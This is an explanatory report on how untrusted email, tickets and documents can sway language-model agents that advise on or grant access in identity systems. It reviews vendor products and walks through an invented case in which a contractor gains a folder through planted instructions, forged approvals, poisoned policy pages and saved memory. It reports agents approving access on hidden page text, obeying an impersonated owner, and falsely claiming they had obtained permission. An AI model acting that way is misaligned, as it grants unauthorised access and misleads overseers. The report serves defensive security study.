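# Language-model agents in access decisions: how untrusted email and documents can change who is granted access

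## What does it mean for a language model to take part in an access decision?

An access decision settles whether a particular person or program may do a particular thing to a file, an account or a computer system. Organisations have long left these decisions to fixed rules and human administrators. They now also use software built on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what should follow the text they receive. This software reads email, finds documents, answers support requests, recommends whether to approve a colleague's access request, and sometimes grants access itself. Much of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning text whose author has no authority over the decision, such as a supplier's email, a job applicant's CV or a support ticket from a stranger. Someone who writes such text may be able to change who is granted access without stealing a password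 or speaking to an administrator.

### One request, from click to answer

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation decides whether that person or program may perform an action on a resource. An employee who enters the right password and the code from her phone has authenticated, but she may still lack authorisation to open the payroll file. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. The distinction matters more when software acts for people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowing which program sent a request does not establish that the program may perform the action for a particular person and task.

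*Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, defines a common format for requests sent between the parts of an access system, such as "Can Alice view document #123?" The OpenID Foundation approved the format in January 2026 (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). When Alice clicks on the document, the policy enforcement point, which carries out access decisions and blocks whatever they do not allow, holds her click and sends a question to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. The question must name a subject (Alice), an action (view) and a resource (document 123), and it may add context such as the time of day. The decision point finds the rules that apply, compares them with the information it has about Alice and the document, and returns true (allow) or false (deny). If the answer is false, the enforcement point must stop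 the request.

A decision point needs a source of facts, which Hu and colleagues call a policy information point. In practice, this is a staff directory or the labels on a file. Each kind of fact has an owner. For instance, the security department might be the authority on clearances, and human resources the authority on names. Some decision points keep no records, so the enforcement point must send the relevant facts with each request. Gazitt and colleagues assume in their design that the decision point must trust the facts it receives. A decision point can therefore apply its rule correctly and still let in the wrong person if somebody gave it a false fact. Conventional systems limit this danger by restricting who may write to the directory.

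Most access rules take one of two forms. Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns people to roles, and each role carries a set of permissions. In an example from *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026), a "Manager" role may approve documents and view sensitive data, while a "Staff" role may only submit reports. Under attribute-based access control, the rule refers to characteristics of the person, the resource and the circumstances. The standard example, from Hu and colleagues, is a rule that every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as someone records her job and department, without any change to the rule. Roles are easier to administer but work poorly for conditions such as location or recent training, because each combination needs its own role.

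Both forms still require judgement. Hu and colleagues observe that access policies start out as sentences in ordinary language, often ambiguous ones, which somebody must translate into rules that a machine can enforce. Somebody must also decide who should have the Manager role, and take it away later. Users accumulate privileges when nobody removes their names from access lists, so organisations run access reviews, which are periodic checks of whether people should keep the access they hold. All of this work involves reading policies, tickets and email threads, and much of a language model's appeal here is that it can read them too.

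### Agents, retrieval and a single stream of text

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as mail, search or an account-management interface. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, and the program around the model (the host) runs that tool. The host adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model uses the result to choose its next step, and the loop repeats. If a user asks what the auditors wanted, the agent might search the mailbox, read four messages, find a reference to a spreadsheet and open the spreadsheet before answering, even though the user didn't ask for any of those steps individually.

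The agent needs rights to do this. Often it has delegated authority, meaning that it exercises rights on behalf of a particular user, usually through a limited token. It may instead have its own account, with wider rights than any one user's. Surapani and colleagues stress that the user who requested the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. A conventional application ties authorisation to an authenticated user and a definite transaction, but in an agent, several planning steps and many documents written by other people can come between the user and the transaction.

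Those documents enter the context through retrieval. A model's training does not normally cover a company's current files, so a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the context beside it. The search typically ranks passages by relevance. It does not check whether whoever wrote a passage should be allowed to influence the answer. When the model starts to write, its context may hold the developer's instructions, the user's request, two pages of company policy and an email from a stranger, all in a single sequence of text.

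A person would tell instructions from data by their source. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a language model has no built-in way to do the same. He contrasts the model with a database. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly built sites would run them. The cure was the parameterised query, which puts user input in a slot that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such slot. It uses everything in the prompt to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an instruction differs from a piece of data only in how it reads. Developers can label the data or train a model to give priority to instructions from the right source. These measures help, but in his view they add a distinction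 that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve the problem completely.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads during a task, and the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to distinguish these attacks from the kind researchers had studied until then, in which a user types hostile instructions directly into the model. In an indirect attack, the user is usually a victim. The attacker needs no login or contact with the system, only a place to leave text where the system will read it. An email can be enough, since the recipient's assistant may process it on arrival. David C gives an example from recruitment. A company has a model score CVs against its requirements, and one candidate hides an instruction in his CV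 to approve him for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has in effect taken part in the decision about his own application.

### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite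 the bills.

Every check had worked correctly, since the customer was entitled to run the compiler and the compiler was entitled to write in the directory. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who had started it, without being able to specify which one it was using for a given file. A program is called a "confused deputy" when someone induces it to use its legitimate rights on behalf of a person who lacks them.

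Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. It could refuse to write to the whole directory, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Customers can't direct that output to the billing file unless they have a capability for it, so the compiler never has to determine whose authority applies.

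With agents, the same failure comes in two versions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes one in which an employee asks an office agent for everybody's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to see the salary database, but the agent is, and it uses its own access rights to answer. The paper formalizes the condition using R, the set of permitted (requester, resource) pairs. A confused deputy occurs when (user, resource) is not in R but (agent, resource) is.

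Suppose instead that the head of payroll asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, and an outsider's email in that inbox causes the assistant to send him the salary file. Both she and the assistant may open the file, so both pairs are in R and the condition detects nothing. The outsider has no right to the file, but he does not appear in the formula. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) gives a definition that fits this case, in which injected content manipulates an agent with legitimate authority into exercising it towards the attacker's goal. To catch this, a system needs provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who could have altered it. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of an agent system, one of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from. An inbox belongs on both maps because the agent needs permission to read it and anyone who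 has the address can add text to it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that the pattern can defeat many kinds of process, with or without AI, but that language models are especially prone to it because their training does not generally teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. The problem is also harder to repair fully in a language model. Tymshare's compiler wrote its statistics at one point in its code and its debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the proper authority to each. In a language model, the user's request and the outsider's email feed the same prediction, so a programmer has no separate points inside the model where each could be given its own authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and he advises designers to assume that the confusion will happen and limit the damage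 it can do.

### Reading, advising and deciding

The possible harm depends on the model's role. It can read data using someone's access rights, advise a person who approves or refuses access, or make the decision itself.

In the reading role, the model makes no access decision. For example, a sales manager asks her assistant to go through the week's mail and gather what she needs for a client meeting. The assistant opens messages and shared files with her delegated authority, and the decision point correctly allows each request because she may open them. An attacker can still obtain data. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the danger that an assistant able to read email, access personal data and send messages might do all of these on instructions in an email it has read. If a message from a supposed client leads the assistant to send out a confidential price list, the outsider obtains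 the list without being granted any access, and the permission records do not change.

When a model advises on an access request, a person still makes the decision. For example, a contractor asks for access to a finance folder. A model reads his ticket, the attached correspondence and the company's policy, then recommends that the folder's owner approve the request, and she does. An attacker can gain a misleading recommendation this way, but how much it helps him depends on how much the owner checks for herself. Greshake and colleagues warned that people may rely too much on a model that sits between them and their information, since it can misstate the contents of documents and emails in a confident tone. The attacker may not need to inject instructions. He can instead supply false evidence, which is an untrue statement offered as a fact for the decision, such as a forged approval from the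 contractor's manager. This can mislead even a model that follows no planted instructions. Access reviews often work the same way, except that the attacker wants to keep access he already has.

When a model has the deciding role, an attacker can obtain the grant of access itself. Suppose an employee writes to the IT help desk and asks to join the group that can see payroll data. An agent reads the message, checks the policy and adds him through its account-management tool, with no person involved. The model can do this without formally being the decision point. Zisad does build a system in which the model has that formal role. It is trained on 10,000 synthetic requests, each labelled according to a set of written policies, and it answers each new request with allow or deny and an explanation. At the help desk, an ordinary decision point may still guard the account-management tool, but it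 checks only whether the agent may add people to groups, which it always allows. Only the model assesses whether this employee belongs in the payroll group, and it relies on text that the employee wrote.

One product can hold all three roles in an afternoon, so a role describes a particular action rather than the software. The attacker's gains also differ in how long they last. A leaked price list is a single, irreversible loss, whereas membership of the payroll group lets the attacker come back every month as an authenticated user with a valid permission, until somebody notices that he should not have it.

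## Where do organisations already use models in access decisions?

Companies that make identity software, which organisations use to manage accounts and permissions, now sell products in which a language model advises on access decisions or makes them. The products below can change permissions or the rules behind them, whereas assistants in the reading role, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, work within existing permissions.

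Almost everything public about these products comes from the vendors. Their documentation is fairly good evidence of how a product works, because customers have to use it to configure the product, but it is poor evidence that the product makes good decisions or withstands attacks. None of the documents discussed here includes an error rate.

### Microsoft's Access Review Agent

In September 2025 Microsoft opened a public preview of an agent that helps with access reviews in Entra, its identity management service. Manmeet Bawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, presented it as a remedy for rubber-stamping, in which reviewers with long lists and little context approve everything. He claimed it would make reviews faster and more secure, and illustrated this with a fictional company rather than measurements.

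An administrator first flagged a review for the agent. Once a day the agent looked for flagged reviews, gathered information about each person on the list, and saved a recommendation to approve or deny. According to Microsoft, a deterministic scoring mechanism produced this recommendation, so the same inputs should always have given the same answer. The inputs were:

- whether the person had signed in
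- how closely she was affiliated with the other people who held the same access
- whether her account was enabled
- whether her employment had ended
- whether Entra had run a job-change process for her in the past 30 days
- what reviewers had decided in earlier rounds
- for access packages (bundles of permissions that people request together), the history of requests and approvals.

After the score was produced, the language model turned the inputs into a written justification. The reviewer could then ask it questions about the case in Microsoft Teams before making the final decision. The model used the saved recommendations and justifications as context for its answers.

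In this design, planted text would have had trouble reaching the recommendation, because most of the inputs are directory or log entries, and a field such as a sign-in date cannot hold an instruction. An attacker could still change the facts those entries record, for example by signing in to a dormant account they had taken over so that it no longer looked inactive. The request history is less certain, because people who ask for access often type a reason, and Microsoft does not specify whether the score or the model used those reasons. The model could also have misled a reviewer by explaining a sound score badly.

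The agent had its own identity, with permission to read about reviews, users, groups and applications and to save its recommendations. Those permissions did not let it keep or remove anyone's access. The reviewer submitted decisions in Teams under her own identity. However, the agent could read more than she could, so its justification could include information that she had no access to outside the review. Microsoft intended and disclosed this.

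Microsoft also excluded some of the most powerful permissions from the preview, including those that come with Entra's administrative roles and with roles over resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The preview handled only single-stage reviews in English with at most 35 decisions.

Microsoft later announced that it would remove the preview on 27 March 2026 and that the agent would not reach general availability. It said it was reassessing the preview based on customer feedback. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a third-party log of edits, records that the agent's section disappeared from Microsoft's overview of Entra agents on 1 April.

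### An agent that proposes the rules

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which is generally available, works on rules instead of individual requests. Conditional Access is the part of Entra that sets the conditions for signing in, such as requiring staff to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Every 24 hours the agent looks for new users and applications that existing rules don't cover, and suggests a new rule or a change to an existing one. Microsoft says the agent can examine up to 300 users and 150 applications in one run, so a single bad suggestion could affect many people.

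Most of the agent's suggestions make the rules stricter, for instance by blocking outdated sign-in methods. It can also recommend exemptions, which are more dangerous. Organisations usually exempt a few emergency accounts, known as "break-glass" accounts, so that a faulty rule can't lock every administrator out. The agent uses text supplied by the organisation to identify which accounts to exempt. Administrators can type custom instructions into a settings field and can also upload one Word or PDF document, as Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent knowledge base* explains. The agent extracts the relevant guidance, even from a longer document about other matters, and writes a summary of its interpretation. It applies the approved version to later recommendations.

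Only a trusted administrator can upload the document, but she may not have written it. Suppose she uploads a policy manual that thirty colleagues can edit, and one of them has added his own account to the list of emergency accounts. His entry is false evidence, so he doesn't need to plant an instruction for the model. She might notice the entry in the summary or in the resulting suggestion. Microsoft describes no check on who wrote which part of the file.

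An administrator must explicitly approve any change to an existing policy. New policies suggested by the agent start in report-only mode, where Entra records what they would have done but doesn't enforce them. Microsoft has become more cautious about letting the agent create even report-only policies. In *What's New in AI for Security from Microsoft Entra?*, Rahul Prakash (2025) described an agent that could create them automatically, and announced an option to require an administrator's review first. Automatic creation was still the default in the February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, but by June the agent could create a report-only policy only if an administrator had switched that ability on.

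The agent's own identity has eleven permissions. Ten let it read data such as audit logs, group memberships and existing policies, and one lets it create Conditional Access policies, apparently only in report-only mode. None lets it edit a policy already in force. When an administrator approves a change inside Entra, the change is presumably made under the administrator's own permissions.

That reading is harder to apply to a preview feature that connects the agent to ServiceNow, a system for handling workplace tickets and approvals. The agent opens a change request for each suggestion, tracks its status, and can make the change automatically once someone approves it. The people who can approve change requests in ServiceNow may not be the people who can edit sign-in rules in Entra. Microsoft does not specify whose identity the agent uses to make the edit. An organisation may well want to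 delegate approval like this, but it then has to protect the change requests as carefully as the sign-in rules.

Approving a suggestion can also change the approver's own rights. If she accepts a suggestion to add users to a policy, Entra creates a group for them and, according to Microsoft, she becomes an owner of that group.

### C1's first agent could grant access

ConductorOne, now called C1, gave a model much more authority. In April 2025 it launched Thomas, an "AI helpdesk agent" that works with the ticketing systems Jira and ServiceNow. In its announcement, *Platform features a suite of AI agents to fundamentally transform identity security* (2025), the company promised to automate access requests and reduce access-related tickets. C1 says that Thomas can approve or deny requests by itself, or that customers can limit it to recommending decisions or routing requests.

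C1's *Evolution of Our AI Agentic Engine* traces the engine's history from an agent called v1, evidently the one behind Thomas. Before v1 could act on a request, it had to gather information about the permission and its risk, the policy that governed it, and the person asking. The model then had to choose exactly one of four actions: approve the request, deny it, reassign it to somebody else, or move it to a different policy. When it had too little information, it tended to reassign the request, to the application's owner if the gap was small and to a manager if it was larger. A configured mode determined which actions were available, so a cautious customer could limit the agent to commenting, or to changing the policy.

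C1 says that v1 approved and denied live requests in customers' production systems, but does not give the number of customers or requests. If this is accurate, language models have already decided access requests outside the laboratory.

Giving the agent only a few actions limits what an attacker can gain. For example, text in a request can't make the agent delete an account if it has no tool for doing so. But changing which policy applies to a request can still be harmful. A policy in C1 is a set of ordinary rules that settles some requests automatically and sends others to a reviewer. One of C1's examples approves every employee's request for everyday software and sends contractors' requests to a manager. If the agent could move an employee's request for something sensitive to a policy like that, the request would be approved automatically. C1 does not say which policies v1 could choose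 from.

The agent also had to handle text from the people whose requests it judged. In *How ConductorOne Built Guardrails Into Our AI Agents*, Gallardo classes the reasons people give for their requests, display names and descriptions of entitlements (the individual permissions that the software manages) as "low trust". ConductorOne therefore uses a quarantined agent, which has no tools for granting access, to read and summarise the untrusted text. A privileged agent, which can approve or deny requests, receives only the processed version. In Gallardo's example, a requester writes that the access is critical for finance and asks for approval. The summary leaves out the plea but keeps the claim about finance, which might be false.

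Other data can influence who approves a request, even when its source doesn't look like part of an access system. Gallardo describes an agent that checks people's status in Slack, a workplace chat service, and in Google Calendar, then assigns a task to someone who is present.

Privileged agents have their own user accounts on ConductorOne's platform, with roles that an administrator can assign. When an agent called Thomas approves a request, the approval comes from its own account. Gallardo says the logs separate agents' actions from people's, so an investigator should be able to see which requests no person reviewed.

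### What C1 changed

C1 said it replaced v1 mostly for engineering reasons. Each new kind of agent needed its own hand-written program to move it from step to step. The agents could use only one tool at a time and had no fallback when the model failed. A second generation put more than a dozen specialist agents on a shared engine, which could run several tools at once and switch to a backup model after repeated failures. This made the service more reliable, but it also means a customer who has tested one model's decisions may sometimes get decisions from another.

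In the second generation, each specialist still needed its own supporting code, and developers had to write more code for each new tool. In June 2026 C1 launched the C1 Autonomous Worker (C1AW), which replaced the specialists with a single agent. The agent uses different "skills", each made up of instructions and a list of permitted tools. Its tools come from a live catalogue that includes the customer's other connected systems, so it can read far more than v1 could.

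C1AW also differs in that it runs with the access of the person who gives it a job. C1's software checks each tool call against that person's permissions, and the call may go ahead, fail, or require an access request first. Scheidler claims in *Introducing the C1 Autonomous Worker* that the agent can therefore never reach anything that person couldn't, and that the audit trail attributes each action to that person's agent identity.

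If this works as described, it rules out the salary-database kind of confused deputy, because C1AW has no more access than its operator. The protection is much weaker when the operator is an approver. For example, she might ask C1AW to clear her pending requests, including one from a contractor who has worded his reason to get the model to approve it. Because she is allowed to approve the request, the agent is too, and every permission check passes.

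Whether she sees the decision before it takes effect depends on the configuration. Scheidler says that customers can set how much C1AW does alone and that sensitive changes go to a human approver. C1 promises that the assistant built into its product always asks the user before making a change. But one confirmation can cover many decisions. C1 also offers a review assistant that accepts commands such as approving every task recommended for approval. It shows a preview first, but the reviewer may check the preview no more closely than she would have checked the original list.

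C1AW also extracts facts from conversations and stores them for recall in later ones. Some of these facts belong to a group instead of one person. Scheidler also suggests having the agent research what each entitlement is for, draft a description and post it to the platform. Gallardo lists entitlement descriptions as untrusted text. An agent could later weigh a request using a description that another agent wrote, with no sign of where the information in it came from. C1's engineering history does not mention the split between quarantined and privileged agents, so it is unclear whether the newer design keeps it.

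### Recommendations at Okta and tickets at the help desk

Okta, another large identity vendor, announced Intelligent Request Recommendations on 9 September and planned early access by Q4 (Okta, 2026). The feature is closer to Microsoft's withdrawn agent than to Thomas, and would advise approvers using request history, usage patterns and the sensitivity of the resource. Okta calls it AI-powered but does not say whether a language model produces the recommendations. The listed inputs do not include the requester's explanation, so planted instructions would be less of a concern if the list is complete.

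Okta also claims that these recommendations can help automate low-risk requests. That could remove the approver from some decisions, which would then depend heavily on who defines low risk and from what data. Okta explains neither. The company warns customers not to base purchases on features it has yet to deliver. Okta's *Product Innovation*, a list of AI releases with entries dated up to 13 November 2026, does not include the recommendations. The list mainly covers products for governing AI agents, so the omission is only weak evidence that the recommendations have not been released.

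Help desks expose a model to more people's writing, because anyone who can open a ticket can supply text. C1's *The AI-native identity security platform* advertises software that creates access requests from help-desk tickets and processes them. If a help desk also turns incoming email into tickets, an outsider may have written the text. An employee's request for his own access is also untrusted content. Some companies use assistants to help people regain access to locked accounts, as Meta has done. A mistake there affects authentication as well as authorisation.

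ServiceNow's approval agent has a narrower role. According to ServiceNow's *Platform Approval assistance AI agent*, it shows a user the requests awaiting her decision, and she approves or rejects each one. The agent still affects what she sees before she decides.

The rights of a ServiceNow agent depend on the customer's settings, which can make it run as the user who invoked it or as a separate "AI user". According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, the system first checks whether the person may invoke the agent. The agent then runs under its configured identity, and each later component checks the identity used by the component before it. If an employee invokes an agent that runs as an AI user, the later checks therefore test the AI user's rights instead of the employee's. Role masking can restrict agents that run as the invoking user, but it does not apply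 to AI users. A customer who gives an AI user broad roles therefore recreates the conditions for a confused deputy. ServiceNow also offers a supervised mode, in which a person must approve an agent's sensitive actions.

### How widely organisations use these products

None of the vendors says how many access decisions its models influence or make. Scheidler writes that C1AW is live for every C1 customer, but that doesn't show how many use it. In its launch announcement, ConductorOne named DigitalOcean, Instacart, Ramp and Zscaler as users of its platform, but didn't say that any of them let Thomas approve requests. Microsoft thanked customers who had tried its Access Review Agent but gave no number.

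The surveys do not show where organisations use models in access decisions. C1 reports from a survey of 508 IT and security leaders at large US companies that 95% of companies already have AI agents doing autonomous work, while 21% have set policy for what those agents may do. The 95% could include companies whose agents only draft sales emails. An earlier ConductorOne survey found that 89% of security leaders planned to implement AI agents in their departments within two years, but that figure measures plans and covers every kind of security work. The company sells products for both markets.

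The table compares the products as their vendors describe them. The entries on who could have written the text are partly inferences from those descriptions.

| Product | What the model or agent reads | Who could have written it | Who decides | Whose identity carries out the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Access Review Agent (withdrawn) | Account and sign-in records, earlier decisions, request history, the reviewer's questions | Mostly automatic records and staff; possibly requesters | The reviewer | The reviewer's |
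| Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent | Sign-in policies, user and application records, custom instructions, one uploaded document | Administrators, and anyone who edited the document before they uploaded it | An administrator, or an approver in ServiceNow | The agent's for new report-only policies; not specified for changes approved in ServiceNow |
| C1's first agent | Policies, risk information, requesters' profiles, summaries of untrusted text | Administrators, requesters, and people who name or describe entitlements | The model, where the configured mode allows it; otherwise a person or an ordinary policy | The agent's own account |
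| C1's Autonomous Worker | The operator's instructions, requests, data from connected systems, stored facts | The operator, requesters and colleagues; possibly outsiders | The operator or the model, depending on configuration; a human approver for sensitive changes | The operator's agent identity, with the operator's rights |
| Okta's request recommendations (announced) | Request history, usage patterns, resource sensitivity; use of a language model not specified | Mostly automatic records and staff | The approver; possibly software for low-risk requests | Not specified |
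| ServiceNow's approval assistance agent | Requests that await approval | Requesters | The approver | The approver's or an AI user's, depending on configuration |

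## How can text in an email or document change an access decision?

In this invented example, Paul is a contractor who has an account at a company but no right to open its finance folder. He emails the help desk to ask for access and attaches a document saying that his manager, Helen, has approved the request. Helen has never heard of the request. The company's policy lets a contractor into the folder if his manager approves. An agent handles the help desk's mail and can search the company's policies, look people up in the staff directory and add them to groups. Anyone in the group "finance-read" can open the folder.

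Paul controls only what he writes, but his text can reach the decision by several routes, and he can combine them.

| Route | What the attacker supplies | Boundary that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Text that directs the agent to do something | Between the organisation's commands and the content its agent reads |
| False evidence | An untrue statement that would justify the grant | Between a claim and a verified fact |
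| Poisoned policy document | A false rule, in a place that the agent searches | Between people who may set policy and people who may add documents |
| Outside text that looks internal | Text that a ticket or record attributes to staff | Between the author of a text and the system that stores it |
| Slanted summary | Material that shapes what a human approver reads | Between the evidence and the agent's account of it |
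| Hand-over to a stronger agent | A claim that one agent passes to another with more rights | Between the rights of the person asking and those of the agent that acts |
| Saved memory | Text that the agent stores and recalls later | Between one request and the next |

### From the inbox to the log

Help-desk software turns Paul's email into a ticket. He can't easily forge his address if the mail system authenticates senders, but he writes the subject, the description and the attachment. The ticket may also show an internal author instead of Paul, either because the software posts incoming mail under its own account or because a colleague pastes his message into a new ticket. Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie*, an article in Romanian, points out that staff can also copy outside material into a company's knowledge base, and that its new location doesn't make it authoritative.

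An agent may also rely on weak signs of identity. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. Someone changed his display name on the chat service Discord to match an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent inferred from the name and tone that he was the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

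Paul can even make one email look like two. The agent's mail tool returns each email as a structured record, with separate fields for the sender and the body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can write text in the body that imitates the punctuation between records. The tool still treats this text as part of one email's body, but the model may process some of it as another email from a sender the attacker chose, which in Paul's case would be Helen.

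Next, the agent searches for the policy on contractors. Paul can influence the result if the search covers anywhere he can write, such as a project wiki or a shared mailbox. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted an email among real messages from Enron, an energy company, and had an agent answer ordinary questions about company procedures. They designed one part of the email to make the search find it and another to make the model disregard every other document. A poisoned policy page could be subtler. It might say that contractors may report their manager's approval themselves. The model would then apply that rule correctly and give Paul access, and it would do the same for other contractors until somebody removed the page.

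An agent may reject a request that conflicts with other records. In a test from *ClawSafety* (2026), an email from a team's treasurer asked for a configuration change. The agent compared it with five local files, found that they agreed with each other and contradicted the email, and flagged a likely fraud. The testers then planted a reference file for the email to cite, but the attack still failed. This kind of check needs independent records, so if Helen normally gives her approvals verbally, the agent has nothing to compare with Paul's attachment.

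The host then assembles the model's context from the developer's instructions, the ticket, the attachment, the policy and Paul's directory entry. Paul chooses the wording and layout of what he submits. He might hide an instruction in the attachment as white text on a white page, which the model would receive but a human reader wouldn't see.

A planted instruction can look like an ordinary part of the task. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested browser agents, which operate websites in a user's signed-in session. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a two-sentence note on that page presented approving someone's access request as a step towards the summary. The note didn't tell the agent to disregard its task. With no defence in place, the agents approved the access in all 53 runs.

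When the agent decides whether to grant access, Paul can exploit a genuine approval. Suppose Helen approved his access to a timesheet folder, and he sends one email asking for both that folder and one she didn't approve. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a related failure with no attacker involved. Models received an email from a colleague asking for a permitted internal task and a message to an outsider that nobody had approved. Some models did both, as though the permission covered the whole email.

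If the model decides to grant access, it produces a tool call that names a person, a group and perhaps an end date. Paul's text can affect these details even when the agent has a legitimate task. In another of Hossen's tests, the user told the agent to approve access to one account, while the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the account named on the page in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none of its eight runs.

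The service that receives the tool call may ask for proof of approval, but this helps only if the service checks what the approval was for. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) describes a service that accepted an approval token as an ordinary field in a request, without checking whether the approval applied to that requester, document and purpose. If a service at Paul's company worked this way, an approval for the timesheet folder might also open the finance folder.

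Finally, the system logs the change. If the model writes the reason for the grant, "approved by Helen" passes from Paul's attachment into the company's records, where reviewers will find it at the next access review. A log of the tool calls is more reliable. In the cases from *When Approval Becomes Execution*, the audit record showed that the service had denied normal access and then allowed it through a token, which an investigator could at least notice. An agent's own report may leave out such details. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent reported that it had "requested and obtained permission" to stop a group of servers, but it got permission only after stopping them.

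### The same request in three roles

In the reading role, the agent can't add Paul to the group because it has no tool for that. Suppose it works for Ruth, who owns the finance folder, and answers routine mail with her delegated authority. A planted instruction could lead it to copy forecasts from the folder into a reply to Paul. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a real vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. False evidence, such as a made-up claim that Helen has agreed to let Paul see the figures, could have the same effect. In either case, Paul would get a copy of the data without any change to his permissions.

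In the advising role, the agent sends Ruth a summary and a recommendation, and she approves or refuses. The summary might say that Paul needs the folder for month-end reporting and that his manager has approved. It repeats Paul's claim accurately but leaves out that he is the only source. Ruth would have to open the attachment, or ask Helen, to discover the problem.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how that omission affects models that approve or refuse other agents' actions. In one test case, an agent proposes to give a contractor temporary read access to a dashboard, and a note states that the action is authorised. When the notes marked this claim as unverified, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky actions. When they omitted the warning, it approved 60%. Some other models approved almost everything even with the warning. Most of the models were small, and a person might be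 more careful, but Ruth can't take the warning into account if it is left out.

A summary can also pass a planted instruction on to the approver. In another 53 of Hossen's runs, the service rejected the agents' attempts to approve access, and in 49 of those the agent's final answer told the user to approve it herself. A confirmation screen may not help if it is based on the same mistaken account. Choi and colleagues found that coding agents asked for confirmation before running an attacker's command, but justified the command by citing a fix from the project's maintainer. The attacker had forged the maintainer's comment, so a user who read the justification had more reason to agree.

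In the deciding role, the agent can add Paul to the group as soon as it accepts his attachment. Splitting the work between a mail agent that reads requests and an identity agent that changes groups may not prevent this. The mail agent might write "manager approval confirmed" in its note, and the identity agent would act on the note without receiving the attachment. If the identity agent runs under its own account, as ServiceNow's AI users can, the permission check confirms only that this agent may edit groups, so Paul gets a change made that neither he nor the mail agent has the right to make.

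A claim in an attachment can affect later requests if the agent saves it to memory. Suppose Paul claims in an attachment that Helen approves his access to finance data, and the agent saves this as a note. When Paul asks for another folder next month, he may not need an attachment. *AgentSys* (2026) describes how injected text can persist in an agent's working memory and alter its later tool calls.

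Even an accurate note can become misleading when a model compresses it. Hu had five models compress notes that marked an authorisation as unverified. Depending on the model, between 36% and 90% of the compressed notes no longer conveyed that it was unverified, although nobody had attacked them. The agent may first record that Paul claims to have Helen's approval, then later shorten this to "Paul has Helen's approval".

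### Why false evidence survives a perfect defence against planted instructions

Suppose the company installs a perfect defence, so that the model never follows an instruction from an email or attachment. This defence doesn't block the statement in Paul's document that Helen approved, because the statement isn't an instruction. Company policy requires the agent to find out whether she approved, and Paul has supplied an answer.

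What the defence misses is easier to see in Choi and colleagues' notation, which divides the model's input into instructions (I), trusted data such as a sender's verified address (D_T), and untrusted data such as the body of an email (D_U). The attacker's text always arrives in D_U. A planted instruction succeeds when the model treats that text as part of I, and the forged email from Helen succeeds when the model treats it as part of D_T. Plain false evidence can succeed without either error, because the model can correctly treat the attachment as an untrusted document from Paul and still accept it as sufficient proof.

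Defences against planted instructions can also do little to stop the forged-record attack. Choi and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.2, which had already been trained to resist planted instructions. Those instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, while text that imitated trusted data succeeded in 49.1%. Their attacks relied on disguise, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would accept a false claim that wasn't disguised.

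Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a situation closer to Paul's case. Users asked an assistant only to read or summarise their mail, and some emails falsely claimed that the assistant was authorised to reply. Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of these emails. SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2%. SecAlign also replied more often than Llama 3.3 to emails that made no such claim, so the training seems to have made it worse in general at identifying what the user had permitted.

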